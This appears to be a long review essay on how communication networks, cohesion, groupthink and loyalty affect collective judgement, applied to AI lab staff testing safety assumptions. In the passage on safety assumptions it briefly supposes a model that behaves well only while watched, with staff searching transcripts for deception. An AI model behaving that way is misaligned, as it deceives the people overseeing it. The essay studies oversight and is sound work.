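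The result also depends on what people tell each other. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* compares "monist" agents, who keep a single set of estimates, with "pluralist" agents, who keep two rival theories in mind, with predictions under each and a probability that each is right. The theories are simplified versions of two old accounts of burning. In one, burning things lose mass by releasing a substance called phlogiston, and in the other they gain mass by taking up oxygen.

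In one experiment, eight pluralists observed only how much gas a burning substance took up, which fitted both the phlogiston and oxygen theories, and eight observed its change in mass, which favoured oxygen. All began by giving the two theories equal probability. When they exchanged predictions but kept their verdicts on the theories private, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston. When they also exchanged verdicts, both groups came to favour oxygen. In another experiment, twenty poorly informed agents changed theory within 600 updates only if other agents told them which theory those agents favoured. Exchanging predictions alone made them slower to change than not communicating, although their predictions improved slightly.

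A lab that circulates test scores might likewise fail to pass on that the people who know the test best have stopped trusting it. But when verdicts are repeated, a listener might count one colleague's opinion five times. The agents blend in each other's verdicts whether these are right or wrong, and in this experiment the well-informed agents happened to be right. The agents also don't choose their experiments, and both theories always remain available, so the simulations don't test whether pluralists would avoid premature consensus in the first place.

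### The cost of keeping alternatives alive

Smaldino and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that sparse links, stubborn members, occasional experiments and many other remedies work in the same way. Each either widens the range of solutions a group considers or delays agreement, so the group explores more before it settles. In one model they review, people found better solutions when they copied each other's imperfectly, with up to half of the elements failing to transfer.

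They compare this to research on the evolution of altruism. Biologists proposed several explanations, including help between relatives and help in return for help, and later came to see them all as ways for cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance.

If two mechanisms both work by preserving diversity, adding the second may bring little benefit. Smaldino and colleagues cite several studies in which well-connected networks did better once something else preserved diversity, as stubbornness does among the scientists in Zollman's model. A lab that already pays a team to pursue the rival method would probably do worse if it restricted what that team can read. However, the principle that diversity helps fails for simple problems, and in some variants of Zollman's model diversity goes with success only under particular conditions.

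The choice between mechanisms then depends largely on their costs, which Wu and O'Connor compare.

| Way of keeping alternatives alive | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer links | A misleading result reaches fewer people | Useful results also travel slowly, and lasting camps may form |
| Stubbornness or mild bias towards one's own view | People keep testing after bad results | Too much of it leads to permanent disagreement |
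| Distrust between subgroups | Each subgroup is slower to adopt the other's view | People ignore good evidence and treat its authors unfairly |
| One group withholds its results | Everyone else explores for longer | Only the group that withholds benefits |
| Funding for unpopular work | Someone tests a method that few people believe in | Those people risk their careers on work that will probably fail |

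Wu and O'Connor favour the last of these, with researchers compensated for taking the risk. They also suggest awarding some grants by lottery when experts disagree about what is promising. Such a scheme needs someone who can see the whole field and direct a budget, which is hard to arrange in academic science but normal in a company.

They do see a use for temporary isolation. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole separately, with different methods, before comparing them. This was meant to stop one team's mistake from spreading to the others, so that agreement between the images would be evidence of their accuracy. Temporary isolation addresses correlated error directly, and it has few drawbacks because it ends on a known date.

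In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare another set of options: network density, community size, the strength of people's initial beliefs, the way they learn, and weak ties between groups. They too find that reducing connections is only one way to improve accuracy, and that gains often require a lot of extra resources. For a lab, this would mean more researcher time and computing power, and possibly a later release.

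### The stomach ulcer story

The best-known historical example of the Zollman effect concerns peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. Šešelja and Straßer summarise the usual history in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease in the 1950s*. From the late nineteenth century, researchers pursued two explanations in parallel, stomach acid and bacteria, and neither won decisively or was severely refuted. A large study in 1954 changed this.

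For the study, Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria in the stomach lining. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that live there. According to the usual account, his result convinced the whole field, and for some thirty years researchers concentrated on acid. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, which turned out to be the main cause of ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

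The story fits Zollman's model very well, and Zollman used it to illustrate the danger.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether events happened in that order. They used digital text analysis to study English-language literature on the causes of ulcers, published in the decade before Palmer's paper. Their findings suggest that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis by then. If so, Palmer's study can't have been the main reason they abandoned it.

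They describe several other causes of the decline:

- Early bacteriologists blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't replicate their results. Edward Rosenow, the most influential of them, looked for the source of infection around the mouth and recommended removing infected tissue such as teeth and tonsils.
- Treatments aimed at acid seemed to work. In the 1940s, surgeons began cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and this remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.
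- Many doctors thought that ulcers had several causes, including stress and personality, so they weren't choosing between two options as Zollman's scientists do.

Researchers also kept finding bacteria in human stomachs, before and after 1954. They dismissed the bacteria as accidental or as a result of the ulcer, and still believed a healthy stomach was sterile. More of the same evidence wouldn't have helped, because they all interpreted it the same way. The problem seems to have been homogeneity more than density, though their scepticism wasn't foolish after decades of failed replications.

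Palmer's paper raises a similar doubt about density. He cited Freedberg and Barron, who had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and had warned about the staining method he used. Anyone who followed up the reference could have read the warning. Neither too little communication nor too much explains why nobody acted on it.

Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't illustrate harm from dense communication, and they suspect that other historical examples will be hard to find. The new dates don't rule out that some earlier result swept through the field as Palmer's supposedly did, but anyone who proposes this now has to identify the result and show that it spread.

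### From simulated scientists to a real organisation

Rosenstock and colleagues call models like Zollman's "how-potentially" stories, meaning that they describe something that might happen in a real community and so deserves investigation. Such a model can show that certain conditions are enough to produce an outcome. In Zollman's model, a group can abandon a better method without carelessness, disloyalty or fear, so investigators who look only for those failings could miss the cause. The model can't establish how often real groups abandon a better method this way, or whether a particular lab did.

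According to Smaldino and colleagues, models of this kind assume that the problem is well defined, that members agree on which of two solutions is better, and that they all want the same thing. But in a dispute about releasing an AI model, people may disagree about what counts as safe enough, and some may have more to gain from the release than others. More diversity of opinion could then produce a stalemate, which someone with authority would have to resolve.

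The models can still help identify what evidence would support each explanation of a lab's mistake. If Zollman's explanation is right, the records should show that staff tried the alternative, that nearly all of them learned of a disappointing result, and that work on it stopped soon afterwards. If conformity was the cause, some staff who kept running the standard test should have privately doubted it. Neither explanation fits if staff never tried the alternative, or if their manager cancelled it over their objections. Radomski and colleagues challenged a famous example largely by checking when the work had stopped, and an investigator with access to a lab's project records could make the same check.

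## Experiments on who talks to whom

Simulated scientists follow whatever rule the modeller gives them. To see what people do, researchers have randomly assigned volunteers to communication networks and given each network the same problem. Random assignment is useful because a close-knit team in an ordinary company may also be more skilled or experienced than a loose one. Results conflict on whether more contact helps, largely because the tasks differ between experiments.

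### Searching for a better answer

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers. Each guess earned a score, and people saw their network neighbours' scores as well as their own. In one experiment, group members tended to settle on similar guesses even when a different number would have scored equally well. In two others, long-range links, which spread information across a group quickly, were an advantage when the problem needed little exploration, but networks of local cliques did better when searching broadly improved scores.

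Researchers often picture such problems as landscapes in which height stands for the score. Anyone who keeps moving uphill will reach the top if there is only one peak, but if there are many, a group can get stuck on a low one, where every small change makes its score worse.

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 players, connected in one of eight networks, searched a map for the most rewarding spot. The networks that spread information fastest did best, although Mason and Watts had expected slower networks to do better on a map with many peaks. Every player had three neighbours in all eight networks, so the density was always 20%. The networks differed in how many steps news had to travel between players, so the result concerns the arrangement of links, not their number.

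*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) reported the opposite result with a different kind of problem. Players made remedies for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Some combinations unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. To get beyond the third step, a player had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

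The players were 144 students in 24 groups of six, and each had 72 tries. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone's remedies after each try. In the other half, players worked in pairs for 36 tries, then individuals took turns visiting other pairs for three tries at a time.

Of the 12 groups with full contact, half completed the third step on path A and a third completed it on path B, but none did both. If the two discoveries had been unrelated, about two groups would have been expected to do both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups completed both, and all seven went on to the fourth step. The groups with full contact were ahead early on, but they found their best remedies after only 35 tries on average and then stopped improving. A player with a good path A remedy who went back to the start of path B would have scored lower for a while.

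Separating the pairs didn't guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths but converged after the visits.

### Contact at intervals

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied how often people could see each other's work. Volunteers in groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. They had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each to improve their routes. Some saw their partners' latest routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

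In a second set of trials, people could also reload their own best route with one click.

| Contact | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Shortest route found when people could reload their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

People who saw each other's work every third round had much shorter routes on average than people who never saw it, and matched those who saw it every round. They did not find the shortest route significantly more often than people with no contact. People who saw each other's work every round tended to get close to the shortest route and then stop exploring. They were within two or three legs of it in 18.5% of rounds but improved from there only 2.9% of the time. With contact every third round, people were this close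 in 10.6% of rounds and improved 8.9% of the time.

Contact after a break helped even the person who already had the best route. Her partners' routes were worse overall but contained correct legs that hers lacked, and they contained more of these after two rounds apart.

Intermittent contact lost its advantage when people could save their best route and reload it. They tried about 20% to 30% fewer different routes, so they had less to learn from each other when contact resumed. Two safety teams that work separately for a month might have the same problem if both start from the lab's standard set of tests.

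### Why the results differ

Derex and Boyd attribute their disagreement with Mason and Watts to the landscape. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could move between any two spots, so a group stuck on a low peak could always reach a higher one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy task, the best combinations weren't available until someone had worked through the earlier steps on both paths. A landscape can therefore have many peaks without early agreement hurting a group's results very much.

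How people learn from each other also matters. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated ten networks and reproduced both results by changing members' learning strategies. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups did better when members adopted the most common solution, and less connected groups did better when members copied the best one. Copying the best solution removes alternatives at once, while members who follow the majority adopt a new solution only after several others have, which gives the group more time to explore.

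An experiment with data scientists fits this pattern. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in pairs, with a fast-network team and a slow-network team working separately on the same problem in each pair. Participants could improve their own statistical model only in small steps, but they could copy anyone else's whole model. They also saw a leader board, meant to encourage them to keep improving. The slow-network teams found better models on average, and their best models were also better.

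Copying the leader does little harm when a problem is easy enough. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) describes a contest in which 733 programmers wrote code to compare and label genetic sequences. Those who could see each other's intermediate results tried a narrower range of approaches than those who worked in isolation, but they did better. Wu and colleagues think they did better because the problem was relatively simple.

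People can also build on each other's ideas instead of copying them. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) presents a model in which members can either copy a better solution or work together on one that neither would have found alone. In this model, poorly connected groups did better when members mostly copied, and well-connected groups did better when they mostly collaborated. Many of the groups that mostly copied did worse than the same members working independently. If members collaborated for at least one round before they began copying, the complete network outperformed a simple chain on both the best answer and the average.

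The choice of score can also reverse a comparison. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, groups in constant contact found better routes on average than groups with no contact, but their best routes were worse. The average is the relevant score for a company whose employees each have to use their own answer, while the best answer matters for a group that needs only one good answer and can recognise it.

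### Seeing opinions without the evidence

In all these tasks, others could see the score for each attempt. But people often have to rely on someone's opinion without knowing what it is based on, so they can receive the same evidence several times without realizing it.

*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) studied networks of 40 people who guessed a hidden fact one after another. Each had a private clue and could see some of the earlier guesses. Later guesses partly repeated earlier ones, but people tended to treat them as independent. Late in the sequence, seeing others' guesses improved accuracy about twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones. Averaged over all 40 people, density made no significant difference to accuracy. Seeing more guesses may help people who guess early, when there is little repetition, but mislead those who guess late.

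Wu and colleagues review related experiments on factual estimates. In one, people who saw others' estimates became more confident as the group's estimates became less accurate. In another, estimates became less accurate in networks dominated by a few central people and more accurate in decentralised networks.

People at the centre of a network can help a group abandon a mistake. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* reports an experiment on seven networks, in which groups tried to solve a murder mystery. To solve it, a group had to give up a wrong answer it had agreed on too early. Centralised groups did better, but not when some links carried information only one way, as they often do online. A lab would have such one-way links if everyone read the research director's posts but the director read few of theirs.

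Sparse links can also preserve mistakes. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) gave people noisy information that they could share only locally. Fewer people settled on the correct action in larger networks with fewer local links and unevenly distributed information, and small pockets of people kept the wrong belief. Everyone wanted the group to succeed, so conflicting interests can't explain the failure.

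### No direct test of Zollman's model

Nobody seems to have tested Zollman's own set-up on people. A direct test would assign groups to a ring or a complete network and have them choose between two methods with nearly equal success rates, as the scientists in his model do.

The closest experiment is probably an online gambling task by Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland. People in groups chose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs and could learn from each other. They conformed more on harder tasks and copied more in larger groups, so large groups facing an uncertain choice were the most likely to herd towards a poor option. But the researchers varied only group size and task difficulty, not who could learn from whom.

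Cost may be one reason for the gap. Zollman found a difference of about eight percentage points between the two networks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with groups of ten, an experimenter would need about 155 groups in each arrangement, or some 3,100 people. Derex and Boyd had 12 groups in each arrangement. A small experiment could easily miss the Zollman effect even if it were real.

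In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five AI agents spend ten rounds looking for formulas that fitted scientific data. The agents either worked independently or communicated in a ring, a star with one agent at the centre, or a complete network. On 100 problems, the ring's errors on new data were about twice as large as the independent agents', averaged on a logarithmic scale. The star and the complete network did not differ clearly from independent work. The ring also did worse on 41 problems when the agents used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

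This result doesn't refute Zollman, because the agents in this ring worked in turn, each reading only the one before it, like a chain of people editing one draft. A single type of formula made up at least 80% of the ring's output in 72 of the 100 problems, compared with 46 for the complete network and none for the independent agents. The ring therefore had less variety than the complete network despite having fewer links, while the agents with no links had the most.

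Shi and colleagues also changed how a team's final answer was chosen, without changing anything the agents had written. When they chose the formula from any round that best fitted the original data, the complete network did about as well as independent work. When they considered only the last round's formulas, its errors were five to six times as large, again on a logarithmic average, though a few very bad cases account for most of this. A team can apparently find a good answer and then lose it before the end. Similarly, a lab summary that records only people's final views might omit a sound objection raised in the second week of testing.

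The agents were not very good scientists. Most of the experiment used a small model from 2024, and even ten independent agents beat always guessing the average on only 38 of the 100 problems. People may also respond to colleagues differently than AI agents do.

### Claims about drugs and genes

Published science offers far more data than any of these experiments, but nobody assigned the scientists to their networks. For *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) collected 51,292 claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue, taken from 3,363 papers. They checked these claims against a separate programme in which robots had tested thousands of substances on many types of cells, at different doses and for different lengths of time. A claim counted as replicated if the robots'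 results showed an effect in the same direction.

Since there are only two directions, chance alone would produce agreement about half the time. The actual agreement rate was 55.6%, or 60.4% for effects that the robots found consistently across conditions.

Danchev and colleagues then examined 2,493 of these consistent effects that more than one paper supported. They called a community centralised if a few authors had written many of the papers on a claim, while most had written only one. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. A claim with a 75% chance of replicating in the least centralised community would have about a 52% chance in the most centralised.

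A claim with many supporting papers, all from a centralised community, was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. Papers that shared authors agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers that didn't. Papers from centralised communities also tended to use the same methods and cite the same earlier work, so their errors were probably correlated, as reviewers' errors are when they share a blind spot.

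The data can't show that centralisation caused the failures. Outside teams may prefer to work on effects that already look solid and leave the doubtful ones to the people who first reported them. There is some evidence of this. Judged by their first papers, claims that eventually gained strong support replicated 72% of the time, compared with 60% for claims that only one paper ever reported. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much the robots' results varied between conditions, but scientists could have had other reasons for thinking an effect was solid. Outside teams that failed to confirm a claim may also not have published their results.

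The study also does not isolate the effect of density. A community can be centralised because one professor co-authors every paper, even if most of its members never speak to each other. When Danchev and colleagues put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support largely accounted for the effects of shared authors, methods and references. So it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from who works with whom and how much from everyone using the same techniques.

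### Which tasks resemble checking a safety assumption

Most of the search experiments gave people an accurate score after every attempt. A lab has something similar when it plants flaws in practice models and counts how many a test finds. Developing better tests for these flaws may well resemble the remedy task, because each technique takes time to build and a new one will probably do worse at first than one colleagues have refined for years. It seems sensible to split this work among separate teams that compare results at intervals, provided they don't all start from the same tests.

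A lab has no score that can test the assumption that success on planted flaws will carry over to a real model that behaves well only while it is being watched. The murder mystery and the sequence of guesses are better comparisons for that assumption because the truth is hidden, each person has part of the evidence, and several opinions may rest on the same clue. The case for keeping people apart is weaker here, since two-way links to a central person helped groups abandon a wrong answer, while sparse links sometimes kept a wrong answer in place. A lab might do better to keep everyone in contact and circulate the evidence behind each opinion, so that staff can see when five colleagues are relying on one transcript.

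A group also has more trouble using its best answer when nobody can confirm it. In the route-finding task, anyone could see which of two routes was shorter. But a researcher who thinks she has found a sign of deception in a transcript has to persuade colleagues who may read it differently. If they don't accept her reading, her finding won't improve the lab's decision.

The volunteers in the remedy and route-finding tasks were also anonymous to each other and earned more money for better answers. They had no manager and no friends in the group, and each experiment lasted a few hours at most. Such experiments can vary density and, with less control, how alike people's solutions become. They include almost nothing like identification, so they can't show whether someone who noticed a flaw in a colleague's answer would be willing to point it out.

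## Do loyal members stay silent? Groupthink and its tests

The best-known theory of why close groups fail to criticise their own plans is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1971. In *Groupthink*, he asked how very able American officials had approved policies that failed badly, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He concluded that they had valued harmony too much to examine their plans properly. He argued that the friendlier a policy-making group is and the higher its team spirit, the greater the danger that groupthink will replace independent criticism.

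One of his examples is the historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy who opposed the Cuban plan. Schlesinger put strong objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and the secretary of state, but asked only a few timid questions in the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside at a party and told him the president had made up his mind and needed everyone's help. At the most important meeting, the president asked members one by one for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger. The memorandum counts as dissent, since it reached people who could act on it, but it didn't make the group discuss the plan's weaknesses.

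Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, a critical reappraisal of the theory, sorts Janis's conditions into three sets:

- **Cohesion.** The group is at least moderately cohesive. Janis thought this necessary but not sufficient.
- **Faults in how the group works.** Outsiders have little contact with it, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no methodical way of reaching decisions, and its members have similar backgrounds and ideologies.
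- **A stressful situation.** Members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or recent failures have shaken their confidence.

In groupthink research, "cohesion" usually means that members like each other or want to belong, which overlaps most with identification. Janis listed homogeneity separately, as one of the faults.

He also described eight symptoms. Members believe that the group can't fail and that its cause is moral, explain away warnings, and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They pressure anyone who expresses doubt, censor themselves, and take silence for agreement. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the leader and the rest of the group.

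Janis expected members of a close group to become less afraid of being punished for speaking up as they felt more accepted. He thought they also developed an inner reluctance to create disunity, which inclined them to believe that the group's plan was sound. An anonymous complaints box would not help much, because someone in this state has little private doubt to report.

### Cohesion as a predictor

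*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the historical and experimental tests of groupthink theory. In the most thorough historical study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' accounts of the groups behind ten government decisions with a profile of ideal groupthink. They agreed with Janis about which of his original seven cases were groupthink. But the push for agreement was strongly linked to faults in how a group was organised and only weakly to its cohesion.

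Another reanalysis, by Clark McCauley, covered eight decisions, all made by cohesive groups. McCauley classed six as groupthink, so cohesion couldn't explain why the other two went well. The best predictors of groupthink were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promoted one option, and homogeneity within the group. These results fit Janis's claim that cohesion is not sufficient for groupthink, but they can't show whether it is necessary, because every group was cohesive.

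President Nixon's circle during the Watergate cover-up may have been such a group. Bertram Raven found that its members had little team spirit or liking for one another, and that loyalty to Nixon held them together. Janis replied that Raven had counted twelve people when only five had made the key decisions, and that those five got on. Staff at an AI lab who defer to a founder they admire may likewise look like a close team from outside, even if they care little for one another.

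McCauley also found that members of the groups behind the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions went along with plans they privately doubted. In the other four groupthink cases, members had come to believe in the plan. So even in Janis's own examples, ordinary conformity sometimes explains the silence better than the inner reluctance he emphasised.

Historical cases have a further weakness, which is that researchers who know how a decision turned out can easily find symptoms to match. Experiments avoid this problem by creating groups and then watching them decide. Esser describes seven experiments that varied cohesion:

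| How the groups differed in cohesion | Effect of cohesion |
|---|---|
| Friends or strangers | None |
| A reward for the best group, or no reward | None |
| Previous work together on class projects, or none | Members shared more of the facts they held |
| Previous work together on class projects (second experiment) | Less self-censorship and more alternatives, but more discouragement of dissent |
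| False feedback that members' attitudes or personalities were compatible | Least disagreement when instructions also restricted the discussion |
| False feedback on compatibility (second experiment) | None at first. When members' own ratings defined cohesion, close groups without a decision procedure disagreed least and decided worst |
| Group labels and talk about similarities | Less self-censorship and more confidence, with poor decisions under threat |

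In three of the seven experiments, members of cohesive groups held back less. The first, by Carrie Leana, provides the best measure. Groups had to recommend the order in which a firm should lay off six employees, and each member knew some facts that nobody else did. Leana counted how many of these facts came up, and the cohesive groups mentioned more of them. This measure captures withholding for any reason, including the inner reluctance that Janis described. Reviewers disagree about the second experiment that used class projects. Esser reports that its cohesive groups discouraged dissent more, but Aldag takes it to show that cohesion increased dissent.

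The leader's behaviour had a more consistent effect. Of five experiments that compared types of leader, four supported Janis and one gave mixed results. Groups whose leaders were directive or had a strong need for power generally considered fewer solutions or shared less information. In Leana's experiment, groups tended to accept a solution that a directive leader had announced early, even though members of these groups privately agreed with their own group's decision less than members of other groups did. Before blaming a safety team's silence on its closeness, an investigator would have to check what the team's manager had said.

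Later work gave the theory little support. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in a role-playing decision exercise. According to Aldag, two results significantly supported groupthink and seven were significant in the opposite direction. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests. The two supporting results are therefore close to what chance would produce, but the seven opposing results are hard to explain that way.

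### What can be said for Janis

Janis's defenders can object that most of these experiments tested cohesion alone, whereas he said it does harm in combination with other conditions. Some of the tests that combined conditions supported him. In the two experiments with false feedback, the harm appeared in cohesive groups that had poor decision procedures or restrictive instructions.

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, tested cohesion together with threat. To make some groups cohesive, they gave them labels and had the members discuss what they had in common. To create threat, they told some groups that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, but so did loose groups that faced no threat. In a later experiment, cohesive groups under threat did better if they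 had an excuse for a possible failure.

Turner and her colleagues think such groups are protecting a favourable self-image, and the effect of the excuse fits this explanation. If they are right, a safety team that prides itself on its testing might make its worst decisions when someone questions the tests. The remedy may be to make failure less embarrassing, since the groups with an excuse were just as close as the others.

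Poor measurement also limits what the experiments can show. When researchers used a commercial questionnaire to measure the eight symptoms, the reliability scores for individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, and at 0.02, people's answers to questions about the same symptom are almost unrelated. Volunteers who have just received a group label are also a weak substitute for colleagues who have worked together for years, and Janis was writing about decisions on war. The evidence is strong against the claim that cohesion generally makes groups decide badly, but less decisive about a long-established team in a crisis.

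### Liking each other and caring about the work

Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, combined nine experiments and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions. But the effect seems to depend on the source of cohesion. When cohesion came from members liking each other, closer groups tended to make worse decisions, especially if the group was large or had a directive leader. Esser notes that this pattern did not appear when cohesion came from commitment to the task or pride in the group. Nine experiments are few for this many comparisons, so the difference is suggestive at best.

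A broader meta-analysis, Mullen and Copper's *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, reached a similar conclusion. It covered performance in general, not just decisions, and found that cohesive groups did slightly better, mainly because of their commitment to the task. Some of the link may also exist because success makes people more attached to their group. That would complicate studies of a fast-growing AI lab, where high morale might result from good work or just from strong sales.

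The findings give some reason to consider friendship and commitment separately when asking whether a lab's staff will challenge each other. A researcher may hesitate to tell a friend that his evaluation is worthless, even if both care deeply about safety. An equally committed colleague who barely knows him would risk less by saying so.

### When loyalty is a reason to object

Janis treated loyalty as a reason members stay silent, but Packer (2008), in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, argues that it can also be a reason to speak up. Objecting takes effort and may lose a person friends. Someone who cares little about a group has no obvious reason to accept that for the group's benefit, and can keep quiet or leave instead.

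Packer distinguishes *dissent*, in which a member challenges a norm to change it, from *disengagement*, in which she distances herself from the group. He argues that people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms more closely than others do. But they can become less likely than others to follow a norm they come to see as harmful to the group, because they then have reason both to object and to stay.

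Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, tested this in four studies. They first asked people about past disagreements in their groups, and those who identified strongly with their group said they had objected for its sake. In two experiments, some people then thought about how a norm could harm their group, and others about how the same norm could harm them personally. Strongly identified members became willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to themselves. The last study found the same pattern in opinions people posted in what they believed was an online chat room.

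In a separate 2009 study, Packer measured how strongly people identified with their group, how worried they were about a problem facing it, and whether they expected other members to agree. Strong identifiers who were more worried privately also expressed more concern publicly, whether or not they expected agreement. Weak identifiers tended to stay silent about their worries. If loyalty simply made people keep the peace, we would expect the opposite.

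The studies don't show how loyal people behave when speaking up could hurt them. Nobody in the chat room could lose a job, a visa or shares in the company by posting an opinion. The experiments also prompted people to think about how a norm might do harm, the step a confident group is most likely to skip. A researcher who believes the standard safety test works sees no harm in relying on it, so her loyalty gives her no reason to object.

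Packer's findings and Janis's theory therefore conflict less than they first seem to. People who identify strongly with a group may be more willing to report the dangers they notice, but may notice fewer of them if the group is homogeneous.

### Feeling safe to speak

Willingness to speak up also depends on how colleagues are likely to react. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is a safe place to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a question that may sound ignorant. Her survey included questions about whether the team held mistakes against people and whether members could raise difficult problems.

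Teams that felt safer did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying things out. This behaviour accounted statistically for the link between feeling safe and team performance. Feeling safe seemed to help because it led to this behaviour, so a team where everyone feels comfortable but nobody discusses errors would gain little.

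In an earlier study of eight hospital units, Edmondson expected well-led nursing teams to have fewer medication errors, but they had more on record. Recorded rates ranged from roughly 2 to 24 errors per thousand patient-days. An observer who didn't know the rates found that staff in the units with more recorded errors talked about mistakes more openly. Edmondson concluded that these units were probably reporting more of their errors, not necessarily making more.

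If one unit makes 20 errors and reports 15, while another makes 30 and reports six, the first is safer and more honest, but its record looks two and a half times as bad. Comparing AI labs by the number of problems they disclose raises the same difficulty. With only eight units, the hospital study can't establish how much of the tenfold difference came from reporting, but it shows why a low count doesn't prove that a unit is safe.

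Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary of the 1999 study, notes that Edmondson separated psychological safety from cohesion because cohesion can suppress disagreement. Close friends may avoid any topic that could hurt one of them, while colleagues who never meet outside work may criticise each other's code every day without resentment. Like identification, psychological safety mostly helps with errors that someone has already noticed.

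### Strong cultures across whole companies

Experiments on small groups last only hours. Studies of companies can follow the effects of shared beliefs for years, but they usually measure profits instead of errors.

The sociologist Jesper Sørensen studied companies with strong cultures, in which employees widely share and firmly hold the same norms and values. In 2002 he reported that in stable industries, these companies had more reliable financial performance than other firms, but that the advantage faded as industries became more volatile. His explanation resembles the trade-off in Zollman's bandit problem. People who agree on how to do things keep getting better at them, but they are slower to explore alternatives when conditions change.

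AI is a volatile industry, so Sørensen's finding gives a lab little reason to expect its strong culture to make it more reliable. But the finding concerns steady profits, which are a poor measure of sound safety judgement. A lab could lose money by delaying a release to repeat a test, and the delay might still be the right decision.

The term "strong culture" also covers both how much people agree with each other and how narrow each person's views are. *Duality in Diversity* (Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2020) separates the two. For example, ten of a company's twenty employees might think it stands only for speed, while the other ten think it stands only for care. At a second company, all twenty might think it stands for both. The same ideas are present in both companies, but employees disagree with each other in the first, while each employee holds both ideas in the second.

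Corritore and colleagues used software to analyse how employees of nearly 500 publicly traded firms described their companies' cultures in online reviews. Firms whose employees disagreed more tended to have worsening profitability, which the researchers attribute to poor coordination. Firms whose individual employees expressed a wider range of ideas tended to have more success with patents and higher market valuations. Goldberg, one of the researchers, warned in an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business that "we still don't know precisely what caused what." Employees at profitable firms may find it easier to agree, for instance, and inventive firms may attract people with broad interests.

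If the second pattern is causal, a lab could keep considering alternatives without dividing its staff into camps. Each researcher would understand the cases for and against the standard test, much like the simulated pluralists who kept two theories of burning in mind. The reviews don't measure this directly, because they cover what employees think the company values, not whether they think a test works. Someone can hold varied and contradictory views of the company's culture without ever having questioned the assumption behind her own experiments.

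### Objections to the plan and objections to the mission

None of these studies isolates a possibility raised by Janis's account of the Vietnam decisions, that a group can accept doubters while limiting their dissent. He cites James Thomson, a historian who had worked in the White House, on how President Johnson's advisers "domesticated" doubters. A doubter remained welcome as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the fundamental assumptions behind the group's earlier commitments. One such doubter was Johnson's aide Bill Moyers, whom the president greeted at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The advisers could tell themselves that they tolerated disagreement, which was true in a limited sense.

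Loyalty may have a similar effect without anyone imposing the limits. In an AI lab, a researcher who reports that a colleague has scored a test wrongly is helping the lab meet its goals. If she argues that no available test can justify releasing the model, she is questioning whether the lab can carry out its mission. If she argues that the lab shouldn't be building such models, she is questioning her own reasons for working there. Loyalty could encourage the first objection and discourage the other two.

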